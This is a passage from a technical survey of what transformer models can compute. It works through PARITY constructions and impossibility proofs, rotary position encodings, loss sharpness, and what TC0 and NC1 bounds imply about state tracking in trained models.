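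The maximum length exists because other positions come close to the target's angle. With g = 1, a position n steps from the target scores C·cos(n). Since 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, the position 44 steps away scores only 0.00016·C less than the target. At 710 steps, almost exactly 113 turns, the difference is about 0.0000000018·C. If a gap of 12 is needed for the other weights to round to zero, C must be about 300 when all other positions are within 18 steps of the target, 77,000 when one is 44 steps away, and 6.6 billion when one is 710 steps away.

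Real heads can combine many frequencies, which helps separate positions that are hard to tell apart with a single frequency. Jerad and colleagues prove that for any chosen length, some combination of angle, scale and precision works. But for a fixed model, the guarantee holds only up to a finite length, and they don't describe exactly what conventional RoPE can do beyond it. Within the guaranteed range, a model that leaves some coordinates unrotated can check both whether a symbol occurred earlier and which symbol came immediately before.

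*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* shows that RoPE's rotations can also supply each position's number in binary if the model may grow with its maximum context length. The construction uses activations with only about log log N bits for a context of N tokens. The paper's simulations of Turing machines, described earlier, need these binary positions.

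## Worked example: PARITY under different assumptions

Changing one or two entries in the checklist can reverse the verdict on whether a transformer can compute PARITY. Transformers with unique hard attention cannot, whatever their encoding and precision, and neither can softmax transformers that have a constant number of bits and round after every addition. The TC0 bound for softmax with logarithmic precision leaves the question open. (Some papers define PARITY as an even number of ones. Reversing the sign of the output converts one version into the other.)

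### Flipping one bit moves the output by O(1/n)

Hahn's lemma limits how far one flipped bit can move the output of a softmax transformer under the conditions given earlier (fixed parameters, bounded encodings and Lipschitz-continuous functions at each position). If every attention score lies between −A and A, each of the n positions gets at most e^(2A)/(n − 1) of the attention weight. For A = 2 and n = 10,001, that is about 0.5%. The flipped bit therefore moves the vectors at other positions, including the end marker where the model computes its answer, by at most K/n, where K is a constant that depends on the weights and grows exponentially with the number of layers.

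For PARITY, flipping any one bit reverses the correct answer. If the model is right on both the original and the flipped string, one output is positive and the other negative. They differ by at most K/n, so both lie within K/n of zero. With K = 100 and n = 100,000 bits, both outputs are within 0.001 of zero, and the model gives the right answer a probability of at most 50.025%. Hahn concludes that the cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer, approaches the level of guessing as n grows.

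The outputs 0.0004 and −0.0004 still have different signs, which is all the sign criterion requires. The lemma rules out a fixed margin but not perfect accuracy. Hahn could not rule out perfect accuracy in his wider claims about logical formulas, because proving that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would separate TC0 from NC1.

### Two layers that get every string right

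Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer softmax transformer that recognizes PARITY correctly at every length. It uses vectors of nine numbers and no attention mask. The input has an extra answer token at position 0, which counts toward the length n, so an eight-bit string has n = 9. The encoding of position i consists of i/n and (−1)^i.

Take the string 01101000, which has k = 3 ones.

**First layer.** A head with equal scores averages over all positions and returns the fraction of ones, k/n = 3/9. It also averages a coordinate that is 1 only at the answer token, which gives 1/n = 1/9. Each position now has k/n, i/n and 1/n, and the feed-forward network combines them into

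(1/n) · [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)].

This equals 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else:

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | answer token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, k − i − 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, k − i) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, k − i + 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
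| Expression in brackets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network has marked position 3 because there are three ones. Which bit happens to be there makes no difference.

The second layer determines, at the answer token, whether the marked position is odd or even. One head gives odd positions a score of 1 and even positions −1, and another head does the reverse. Each head averages the marks, and the model subtracts the second average from the first. Position 3 gets a weight of 0.214 from the first head and 0.024 from the second, so the output is (0.214 − 0.024)/9, or about 0.021. Because this is positive, the model accepts. If the string had a fourth 1, the mark would be at position 4, the output would be about −0.017, and the model would reject.

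The output shrinks quickly as n grows. For even n it is ±1.52/n², which is smaller than the 1/n that Hahn's lemma allows. On 999 bits it is ±0.0000015. Chiang and Cholak implemented the model and found that it was perfectly accurate on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but that its cross-entropy was close to that of a coin toss.

Both encodings are easy to compute, and neither contains the string's parity. The alternating one is a cosine wave, though with a higher frequency than any in the original transformer. The other, i/n, is a real restriction because it changes whenever the string gets longer, so a decoder cannot use it.

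### Restoring the margin with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation with ε = 0 solves the shrinking-output problem because it can magnify differences by an arbitrarily large factor, which breaks the assumption that this factor is bounded.

Chiang and Cholak store every number x together with −x, so each vector has mean zero and normalisation only rescales it. In this construction, rescaling by a positive factor never changes the sign of the answer. An additional layer then sets every entry to zero except the output s and its negative, leaving the vector (s, −s, 0, ..., 0), which has 18 entries and a variance of s²/9. However small s is, normalisation turns this vector into (3, −3, 0, ..., 0) if s is positive and (−3, 3, 0, ..., 0) if s is negative. The last linear map can multiply the 3 by a large enough constant to bring the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as desired.

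With ε = 0.00001, normalisation can magnify a number by at most 1/√ε, or about 316, which raises the output on 999 bits to only 0.0005. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that this limitation extends beyond PARITY. In their model, no non-constant Boolean function keeps a fixed margin at all lengths if ε is above zero. Any such function has two strings that differ in one bit and need different answers, and one such pair at each length is enough for the argument.

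### Encodings that do not depend on the length

Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, replace i/n with positional encodings that don't depend on input length, but add a third layer to do so. Their construction uses neither a mask nor layer normalisation.

Uniform attention can compute any function f(n) of the length n from a fixed positional encoding. If position i carries the number i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1), the sum over n positions is n·f(n), and the average is f(n). For f(n) = ln n, the first three positions carry 0, 1.386 and 1.910, and their average is 1.099, or ln 3.

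Position i still cannot compare its own number with k, because the model has k only as a fraction of n and a ReLU network cannot divide i by n. The second layer gets around this with unequal weights. It gives each one a weight proportional to 1 and each zero a weight proportional to α/n, where α = 0.01. The share of attention that goes to the ones is then

γ = 1/(1 + α/k − α/n) ≈ 1 − α/k + α/n.

The terms with k and n are now separate, so position i can compare α/k with its own α/i by addition. After a small correction for the approximation, its score is highest when i = k. For eight bits with three ones (this model has no answer token, so n = 8), position 3 scores −0.0000083 and position 4, the next highest, scores −0.00084.

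The last layer multiplies these scores by a large function of n and averages the values (−1)^i. A factor of about 6,000 would give position 3 a lead of 5 here. Kozachinskiy and Steifer choose a factor large enough for every string of length n but give no bound on how fast it grows with n. A separate check handles the string with no ones.

This construction needs γ and n at every position, so it does not work with a causal mask. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes this restriction with a four-layer model in which only the last position has to gather information. The other positions supply only their bit and their encoding, so hiding later positions from them makes no difference.

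1. The first layer splits the string into an even number M of interleaved strings. Each keeps every M-th bit, has zeros elsewhere, and gets one extra 1. The extra ones cancel out because M is even. Each piece then has at least one 1, and only a small share of its bits are ones.
2. For each piece, a head computes a number γ between 5 and 10 from the number of ones k, with the same trick of unequal weights.
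3. The next head gives position j a weight proportional to j^γ and averages j¹⁰. The result is close to n¹⁰·(γ + 1)/(γ + 11), which still depends on k but is large enough to create wide gaps between scores.
4. The last head's scores peak at position k, with a lead of order n⁶, and it reads (−1)^k there. A feed-forward network combines the answers for the M pieces.

On long strings, each of these readings is close to 1 or −1, so the model's margin does not shrink, even without layer normalisation. Hahn's lemma does not apply because the encodings are unbounded.

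Kozachinskiy and colleagues stress that their encodings grow only polynomially, which makes the construction possible at practical lengths. A polynomial bound is better than none, but this polynomial is steep. After about 7,100 tokens, j¹⁰ exceeds the largest number that single precision can store, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

*The Transformer Cookbook* gives an alternative construction that needs two layers, works with a causal mask, and uses no positional encoding apart from a start token, but it relies on hard attention and on ε = 0. No known construction combines two layers, softmax attention, a causal mask, bounded encodings and a positive ε.

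### Why one layer is not enough

Until 2026, nobody knew whether a single layer could compute PARITY. The communication arguments described earlier do not help, because splitting the string into two parts requires communicating only one bit between them, the parity of one part.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues instead use average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. On 101 bits, PARITY has an average sensitivity of 101, while MAJORITY's is about 8 because a flip can change the answer only when the counts of 0s and 1s differ by one.

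The proof fixes the last bit so that the query at the last position is constant. A head's output is then one sum divided by another, where each term depends on a single bit. Any function of a single bit is linear, so the output is a ratio of two linear functions of the input. A feed-forward network of fixed size turns such ratios into an answer that depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of bounded degree. By a theorem of Daniel Kane, the average sensitivity of such an inequality, meaning the average number of single-bit flips that change whether it holds, is at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer is therefore also at most roughly √n, while that of PARITY is n.

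The result holds with unlimited precision and any positional encoding, even one that depends on n. The √n bound cannot be improved much, since one head can compute MAJORITY, which reaches it. Chiang and Cholak's construction computes PARITY with two layers, so two is the minimum depth for PARITY with softmax attention.

### How many heads for how many bits

This impossibility result assumes that the layer has a fixed size. If the feed-forward network can grow with n, one attention head is enough. The head outputs the fraction of ones, and a feed-forward network with about n units uses that fraction to determine whether the count is odd.

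Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, measures the trade-off. Suppose h heads feed into a rational function of degree p, meaning a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most p. If the result has the right sign for PARITY on every n-bit string, then

hp ≥ n/4.

Each head's output is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2, since its terms depend on the last bit and one other. Adding h heads gives degree at most 2h, and a read-out of degree p raises this to at most 2hp. A rational function that computes PARITY needs degree at least n/2, so 2hp ≥ n/2. With 32 heads and a linear read-out (p = 1), the bound rules out strings of more than 128 bits, however long the vectors are. For a ReLU read-out of width m and fixed depth ℓ, Hsu proves that h·m^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to n, provided the margin shrinks no faster than a power of n.

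*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with k heads and a linear read-out can compute PARITY on k bits but not on k + 1, regardless of precision or vector length. The model has no feed-forward network and produces its output at a fixed query token.

The case of one head and two bits shows the idea. The denominator of softmax is positive, so the sign of the output is the sign of the numerator N. Each term of N depends on at most one of the two bits, which forces

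N(00) + N(11) = N(01) + N(10).

PARITY requires the right side to be positive and the left side to be zero or negative, so no parameters work. With k heads, multiplying by all the denominators gives a sum of products of k factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product omits at least one of the k + 1 bits. If we add the results for all strings with an even number of ones and subtract those for all strings with an odd number, every product cancels, which again contradicts PARITY.

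For the construction, let c be the number of ones and give head j the denominator c + j. Two heads can then handle two bits with the output

(c + 4.75)/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2),

which is 0.375 for no ones, −0.042 for one and 0.063 for two. The sign alternates as required, with positive meaning even. Each additional bit needs one more change of sign, and each additional head provides it.

Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, give a computer-checked proof of a more general rule, which the language model GPT-5.6 SOL derived. For any function that depends only on how many ones the input contains, the number of heads required equals the number of times the answer changes as the count of ones rises from 0 to n. MAJORITY changes once and needs one head, "exactly three ones" changes twice and needs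 two (on strings of more than three bits), and PARITY changes n times and needs n. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, extend this result to polynomial read-outs in a model without positional encodings, where a combination of heads and degree is enough exactly when their product is at least n. For 100 bits, that could be 100 heads with a linear read-out or ten heads with a polynomial of degree ten.

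None of these counts limits a model with more layers. Chiang and Cholak need only two heads per layer for strings of any length.

### Solutions in sharp minima

Transformers that compute PARITY exist, but training rarely produces one that works on long strings. Chiang and Cholak's model suggests why. It uses a weight whose correct value is 1 to compute k/n. If the weight is 1.01, the model marks position 101 for a string with 100 ones and gives the wrong answer. For a string with 500 ones, the error in this weight has to stay below 0.1%. When Chiang and Cholak varied the weight, the cross-entropy oscillated so fast that even a small deviation would make it hard for gradient descent to recover the correct value.

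Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that such fragility is unavoidable for a large class of models. They start with a trade-off for transformers with layer normalisation:

C · (average of B²) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n.

Here B measures how much layer normalisation magnifies differences across all layers, H is the number of heads, and C depends on the size of the weights and encodings. For PARITY the right side grows roughly as √n, so either B or C must grow with input length. For MAJORITY and FIRST, the language of strings that start with a 1, the right side does not grow.

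Large magnification makes a model brittle. If normalisation turns 0.0000015 and −0.0000015 into clearly different answers, a small change in the weights that adds 0.0001 to each number makes both positive, and the difference is lost. Hahn and Rofin measure this as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all parameters except the encodings move a small distance in a random direction. For a model that computes PARITY with outputs of 1 and −1, and whose vectors are long compared with its depth, the sharpness approaches a value close to 1 as the strings get longer, about the same as if every output were replaced with 0. This holds however small the parameter change is, if the strings are long enough.

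In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of models trained on PARITY rose steadily with length. For MAJORITY and FIRST, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In models learning PARITY on 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly just as the sharpness jumped, as one would expect if training had to find a narrow minimum.

The theorem has limits, most of which Hahn and Rofin state themselves. It describes the loss landscape but not how training moves through it, does not specify how long the strings must be, and applies only to encoders without a causal mask. It also requires C to stay bounded, which excludes the four-layer construction with its growing encodings. That construction is also fragile. If a constant share of the bits are ones, a relative error of order 1/n² in one of its terms is enough to move the peak to a neighbouring position.

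Kövér and colleagues study how much of the parameter space each function occupies. They prove that, with ε = 0 and sufficiently wide vectors, almost every choice of parameters gives a model with some strings of sensitivity zero at every large enough length. PARITY has no such strings, so the parameters that compute it at all lengths have zero volume, and random initialisation misses them. The same is true of FIRST, where every string has sensitivity 1. Under MAJORITY, most strings have sensitivity zero, so the theorem does not exclude it.

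They call functions like PARITY "provably unlearnable", which claims more than they prove. The solution to fitting a straight line is also a single point with zero volume in parameter space, and gradient descent finds it easily. Zero volume makes a function hard to learn only if parameters close to the right ones don't work well enough. Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that this is the case for PARITY on long strings. It doesn't show this for FIRST, which transformers do learn, although they can fail on strings much longer than those in training.

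Intermediate tokens remove the sharpness. If the model writes down the parity of the bits read so far, each new token depends on only one bit and the previous token, so its sensitivity stays constant. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness in such models even at lengths of around 300. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper bound on the test error of learners that prefer flat minima. For PARITY, the bound grows exponentially with length if the model answers immediately, but only linearly if it writes the steps. This contrast agrees with the sharpness results, although a growing bound does not prove that the error grows. Steifer proves that attention-only decoders with constant precision, fixed depth and vectors of length proportional to log n need a number of intermediate tokens that grows at least as a power of n to compute PARITY.

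### The verdicts

The rows without intermediate tokens assume a fixed number of layers.

| Assumptions | Can it compute PARITY? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention, any encoding, any precision | No | Fixing a few bits makes the model ignore most of the others |
| Softmax, constant precision, rounding after every addition | No | The model stays inside AC0 |
| Softmax, bounded encodings, no layer normalisation or ε > 0, fixed margin | No | One flipped bit moves the output by only O(1/n) |
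| Softmax, two layers, encodings i/n and (−1)^i, no mask, sign criterion | Yes | The model marks position k and reads whether k is even |
| The same with one more layer and layer normalisation with ε = 0, fixed margin | Yes | Normalisation magnifies any difference to full size |
| Softmax, three layers, unbounded encodings independent of n, no mask | Yes | Unequal weights separate k from n |
| Softmax, four layers, encodings that grow polynomially, with or without a causal mask | Yes, with a fixed margin | Large encodings make attention focus on position k |
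| Softmax, one layer of fixed size, any encoding, any precision | No | Average sensitivity is about √n at most, and PARITY needs n |
| Softmax, one layer, h heads, linear read-out | Only up to h bits | Each head provides one change of sign |
| Softmax, one intermediate token per bit | Yes | Each step depends on one bit and the previous token |
| Softmax encoder trained to answer at once on long strings | Possible in principle, rarely found | With bounded weights and encodings, the solutions lie in sharp minima |

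## Deciding what a theorem says about a trained model

Suppose a language model reads a list of moves that shuffle five cups and gives the correct final arrangement. Researchers in interpretability, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks, want to know how it does this. An expressivity theorem seems to narrow the possibilities:

1. Tracking five cups is outside TC0.
2. Every transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and no intermediate tokens stays inside TC0.
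3. This model is such a transformer.
4. So it cannot be following the cups move by move. It must be using a heuristic that suits the test inputs, or a parallel shortcut. If it does write intermediate tokens, it must be relying on them.

The same argument can be made about any other task and class. Steps 1 to 3 imply that the model gives a wrong answer on at least one list, of unspecified length. They imply nothing about how it handles the lists it gets right, so step 4 is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The earlier steps can also be false.

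### Is the model inside the idealisation?

For an AC0 bound, the attention rule often decides whether step 3 holds. A model with unique hard attention that seems to compute MAJORITY must be using a heuristic, such as checking a few positions and guessing, but a softmax head can average the bits. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that trained transformers learn MAJORITY and still solve it on strings longer than those in training. For MAJORITY, then, it is wrong to conclude that real models must be using a heuristic.

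For the five-cups problem, switching between softmax and average hard attention makes no difference. Extra bits of precision don't help either, since Chiang's TC0 bound allows polynomially many. The assumptions to check are depth, intermediate tokens and, less obviously, how much each position can compute on its own.

One of the theories Altabaa and colleagues compare is based on massively parallel computation, in which many machines each hold a small part of the input, can compute any function of it, and exchange a limited amount of data in rounds. A constant number of rounds is enough for every problem in NC1, including the cups problem. Given a million moves, each of 1,000 machines combines a block of 1,000 moves into one rearrangement, and a single machine then combines the 1,000 results. A transformer of constant depth can simulate this if its positions can apply any function to sufficiently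 long vectors.

Under that idealisation, the impossibility result no longer holds, even with attention and precision unchanged. The idealisation is unrealistic, though, because a feed-forward network has two linear maps with a ReLU between them, and combining a long block of moves inside it is no easier than the original problem.

### Membership in the class is not an ability

People also wrongly infer that transformers can do a task because the task and transformers are both in TC0. The upper bound only rules out tasks outside TC0. MAJORITY is in TC0, for example, but softmax attention with fixed precision and rounding after every addition cannot compute it.

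When a model writes out its reasoning, the fact that the task is in TC0 does not show that the model could have answered immediately. To show that the written steps were unnecessary, someone would need a construction that fits the model's size, or an experiment in which the model answers without the steps.

### Which conclusions rest on a conjecture

Step 1 of the argument about cups is unproved, because it assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. Other limits on transformers depend on other assumptions, and some depend on none:

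| Conclusion | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Unique hard attention cannot compute MAJORITY | None |
| Softmax attention with logarithmic precision cannot compute the permanent of a matrix | None |
| One small attention layer cannot solve Match3 | None |
| Several small attention layers cannot solve Match3 | The statement itself is a conjecture |
| A model of fixed depth with logarithmic precision cannot track five cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
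| The same model cannot decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates a string | L-uniform TC0 ≠ P |
| Intermediate tokens in proportion to n are not enough for every context-free language | Parsing such languages takes much more than n² steps |

In the Match3 task, a model receives N numbers and must decide, for each one, whether it and two numbers from the list add up to zero modulo some M. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) proves that a single layer fails unless the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the bits of precision grows almost in proportion to N. The proof limits how much information attention can carry, so it doesn't depend on a conjecture. For several layers, the paper only conjectures a similar limit.

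The last row comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The fastest general parsing methods rely on matrix multiplication, and in October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply matrices in about n^2.25 steps. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI has since proved that arithmetic circuits cannot do better, but nobody has proved this for Boolean circuits. A parser that needs only about n² steps therefore remains possible, and it would remove the reason for the limit in that row.

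### TC0 and NC1 in December 2026

As of early December 2026, whether TC0 equals NC1 is still an open question. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, described it as unresolved in August, and Altabaa and colleagues treated TC0 ≠ NC1 as a conjecture in October.

Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are weak. A threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 1/2.41^d) wires to compute PARITY. The exponent is 1.012 at depth five and 1.00015 at depth ten, so the bound quickly becomes almost linear. To separate TC0 from NC1, it would be enough to prove that threshold circuits of every constant depth need at least n^1.01 wires to evaluate Boolean formulas, a problem that is complete for NC1.

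AI systems proved several famous lower bounds in November 2026, but none of them settles whether TC0 and NC1 differ. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result concerns algebraic circuits and gives no technique for separating ordinary Boolean classes. OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication yields a bound for Boolean circuits. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, a circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. This bound cannot separate TC0 from NC1 either, because a constant-depth circuit can check for duplicates by comparing every pair.

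Conjectures about running time fared worse. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis and with it the strong version (SETH), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) relied on SETH in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* to argue that attention takes quadratic time, and *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) relied on it for limits on faster architectures. SETH also implied the 3-OV hypothesis, which *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) used for its running-time bounds. These claims may still be true, but SETH no longer supports them. The AC0 and TC0 bounds never depended on any of these hypotheses.

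A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would make step 1 of the argument about cups a theorem but would not change the other steps. A proof that the classes are equal would remove the impossibility result, but it would not show that a transformer of fixed depth and width can track the cups, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what such models can compute.

### Lists of limited length

Even if TC0 and NC1 differ, the theorem guarantees a failure only at some unspecified length. A large enough lookup table would get every list right up to a real model's maximum context length, so the useful question is how large the network has to be.

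With two possible moves, there are about 10³⁰ lists of 100 moves, so no real network could store them all. A model with 32 layers can follow shorter lists without storing them, by applying one move per layer for up to about 32 moves. This contradicts the claim in step 4 that it cannot follow moves in order.

A layer can also handle several moves at once. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which each of √T layers handles √T moves of a list of length T. Ten layers could process 100 moves in blocks of ten. With two possible moves, there are only 1,024 possible blocks, so a table of them fits easily into a large feed-forward network. For 10,000 moves, each block would contain 100 moves and the table would again be impossibly large.

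When a model correctly tracks cups through 20 or even 100 moves, the TC0 bound does not rule out an ordinary sequential method. Over thousands of moves, such a method requires more layers or units than the model has, so a model that answers immediately needs a method that requires fewer.

### Combining moves in pairs

Tracking the cups is an example of state tracking, which means following something that changes with every input symbol, such as the board in a chess game or the value of a variable in a program. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of moves. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth and modest width.

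Like the circuit described earlier for the cup problem, the network combines neighbouring moves in pairs, which it can do without first computing the cups' positions. Suppose "swap" exchanges the first two cups and "rotate" moves the first cup to the end. Applying swap, rotate, swap, rotate to ABCDE gives BACDE, ACDEB, CADEB and ADEBC in turn.

The shortcut first combines each swap with the rotation after it, which the model can do for both halves of the list at the same time. The combined move leaves the first cup in place and sends the second to the end. Applying it twice turns ABCDE into ACDEB and then ADEBC, which is the same result in two rounds.

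The construction by Liu and colleagues may use different weights for each list length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) instead use the same weights for every length and repeat a block of layers about log n times. Their construction assumes average hard attention, numbers with at least on the order of log n bits, and a learned mask that selects which parts of a vector each layer reads.

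To combine the right pairs, the transformer must compute each position's place within its block, which takes division with a remainder. Merrill and Sabharwal build a seven-layer component that does this division. To divide 7 by 3, for example, position 7 finds the nearest multiple of 3 at or before it, which is 6, and copies the quotient 2 stored there. It then counts the positions that share this quotient, leaving out the first. Only positions 6 and 7 share it, so the remainder is 1.

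The same construction gives figures for ordinary models with a fixed number of layers:

| Layers | Longest string, any regular language | Largest graph, checking whether two points are connected |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 | About 440,000 symbols | About 2.1 billion points |

For regular languages, which include the cup problem, every four extra layers double the input length. The figures are guarantees that suitable parameters exist under the paper's assumptions. A better construction might handle longer inputs with the same depth, and training might find no solution. Still, these figures show that the asymptotic theorem constrains an 80-layer model very little, since a context of 440,000 symbols covers most practical uses.

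Other resources are less efficient substitutes for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove, under standard conjectures, that a model of fixed depth would need its width to grow faster than any polynomial in n to compensate. In their experiments, the depth models needed to learn hard regular languages grew with log n, close to what the theory predicts.

### Why five cups and not three

Many tasks that look sequential need only a fixed number of layers. One example is tracking three cups under the same two moves. Swapping and then rotating turns ABC into ACB, and so does rotating backwards and then swapping. We can therefore move every swap to the end of the list of moves, as long as we reverse each rotation that has an odd number of swaps before it.

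In the list swap, rotate, rotate, swap, rotate, the first two rotations each come after one swap, so each counts as −1. The last comes after two swaps, so it counts as +1. The total is −1 and the two swaps cancel, so the list is equivalent to one backward rotation, which turns ABC into CAB. Carrying out the list step by step also gives CAB.

The number of swaps modulo 2 and the signed number of rotations modulo 3 are therefore enough for any list. A transformer can compute these two counts one after the other in a fixed number of layers if its feed-forward networks can grow with the length of the list.

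Liu and colleagues extend this to every "solvable" automaton using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a 1965 result that breaks automata into simple parts. For solvable automata, the parts are modular counters and memory cells that store the latest value written to them. The number of layers depends on the number of states, not the input length. With five cups, an even number of swaps can produce 60 arrangements, which do not break down into counters in this way. The problem is therefore complete for NC1, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no shortcut of constant depth and polynomial width exists at logarithmic precision.

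An even shorter shortcut exists for tracking a robot in a corridor that steps left or right unless a wall blocks it. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers, if wide enough, can do this for a corridor and a list of moves of any length. The model finds the last time the robot was at a wall and can ignore every earlier move. A task may therefore not be inherently sequential, even if the obvious program for it has a loop.

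### Written steps

With intermediate tokens, the model can write down the arrangement after each move, so it needs no shortcut. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) confirms that with average hard attention, logarithmic precision is enough to simulate a Turing machine using about one token per step. For the cups, on the order of n tokens are enough.

The number of tokens needed is much less clear. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if TC0 ≠ NC1, it must grow faster than log n, where n is the input length. For a list of 1,000 moves, log n is about ten, far below one token per move. Stronger bounds are hard to prove. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) obtains bounds of order n or n log n for several problems. It explains that a quadratic bound, for example, would also prove a lower bound on the running time of Turing machines, and such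 bounds have been extremely difficult to prove even for NP-complete problems.

The intermediate tokens must contain information about the moves. Svete and colleagues showed that a model of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even with polynomially many filler tokens, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, filler tokens will not be enough at some lengths. But the theorem does not require this information to be human-readable. A model could encode each arrangement in an arbitrary choice of words.

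A model may also write out steps without using them. Given a list of 50 moves, a 32-layer model may be able to find the answer in one pass and still write a plausible derivation. Before claiming that the model must depend on its written steps, a researcher should measure how long a list it can handle without them. The figure of 107 symbols cannot replace this measurement because it comes from one hand-built construction.

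### Looking inside trained models

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned language models to combine permutations, then examined their internal activations. They found two mechanisms. Some models combined neighbouring moves in much the same way as the logarithmic-depth constructions. Others first computed whether the total permutation was even or odd, which narrows the 120 possible arrangements of five cups to 60, and then used the combining method to choose among those. Models with the first mechanism tended to generalise better.

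The impossibility theorem is compatible with both mechanisms and with many others. The constructions were the better guide to what these models do, because they describe specific mechanisms that researchers could look for.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues also support this. With ordinary training, shallow transformers learned shortcuts for many kinds of automata, even though finding such shortcuts can be computationally hard in the worst case. However, the shortcuts were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input, including longer lists. When Liu and colleagues instead trained models to write out intermediate states and encouraged attention to recent tokens, the models learned the step-by-step method.

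### What the theorem does exclude

If a model meets every assumption and any conjecture involved is true, the theorem shows that the model has not learned an algorithm that is correct at all input lengths. This is useful when someone extrapolates from perfect test scores.

A simpler argument, which needs no complexity theory, rules out a specific algorithm at a specific length. A 32-layer model that answers at once cannot work through a list of 1,000 moves by applying one per layer. It might still handle the moves in blocks, combine them in pairs, or use a heuristic that is usually right.

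Experiments can distinguish these possibilities. If the model applies one move per layer, the arrangement after ten moves should become readable in its activations around layer ten. If it combines moves in pairs, the combined effect of each short block of moves, even one near the end of the list, should appear before the effects of longer blocks. If it uses a heuristic, its errors should cluster on lists where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, even short ones.

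Even when a theory correctly predicts that a model will fail, the failure may have a different cause. Several theories predict that transformers fail on PARITY because they cannot express it. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers failed to fit even their PARITY training data, which suggests that the obstacle lies in training.

### How the conclusion reverses

A theorem can rule out an operation as ordinary as previous-token lookup, which means reading the symbol immediately before the current one. In the arithmetic that Li and Cotterell use, a softmax model with fixed precision and no positional encoding cannot do this at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer does it by having one layer give position i the number i − 1 and another attend to the position with that number.

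| Task | Idealisation | What the model "must" do | What it may do under another idealisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Unique hard attention, any encoding, any precision | Use a method that fails on some strings | Average all the bits with one softmax head, if precision grows with log n |
| MAJORITY | Softmax, fixed precision, rounding after every addition | Use a method that fails on some strings | Use the same averaging head with only a few bits, if the sums stay exact until the end |
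| Previous-token lookup | Softmax, fixed precision, causal mask, no positional encoding | Rely on which symbols occurred earlier, without being able to single out the latest | Attend directly to the previous position, with rotary encodings up to some maximum length, or with average hard attention and logarithmic precision |
| Tracking five cups | Fixed depth, logarithmic precision, no intermediate tokens, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1 | Fail on some lists, even if a shortcut or heuristic works on all those tested | Combine moves in pairs at every length, if depth grows with log n |
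| Tracking five cups | The same | The same | Follow the cups move by move, if it can write a token after each move |

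## Testing the predictions on trained models

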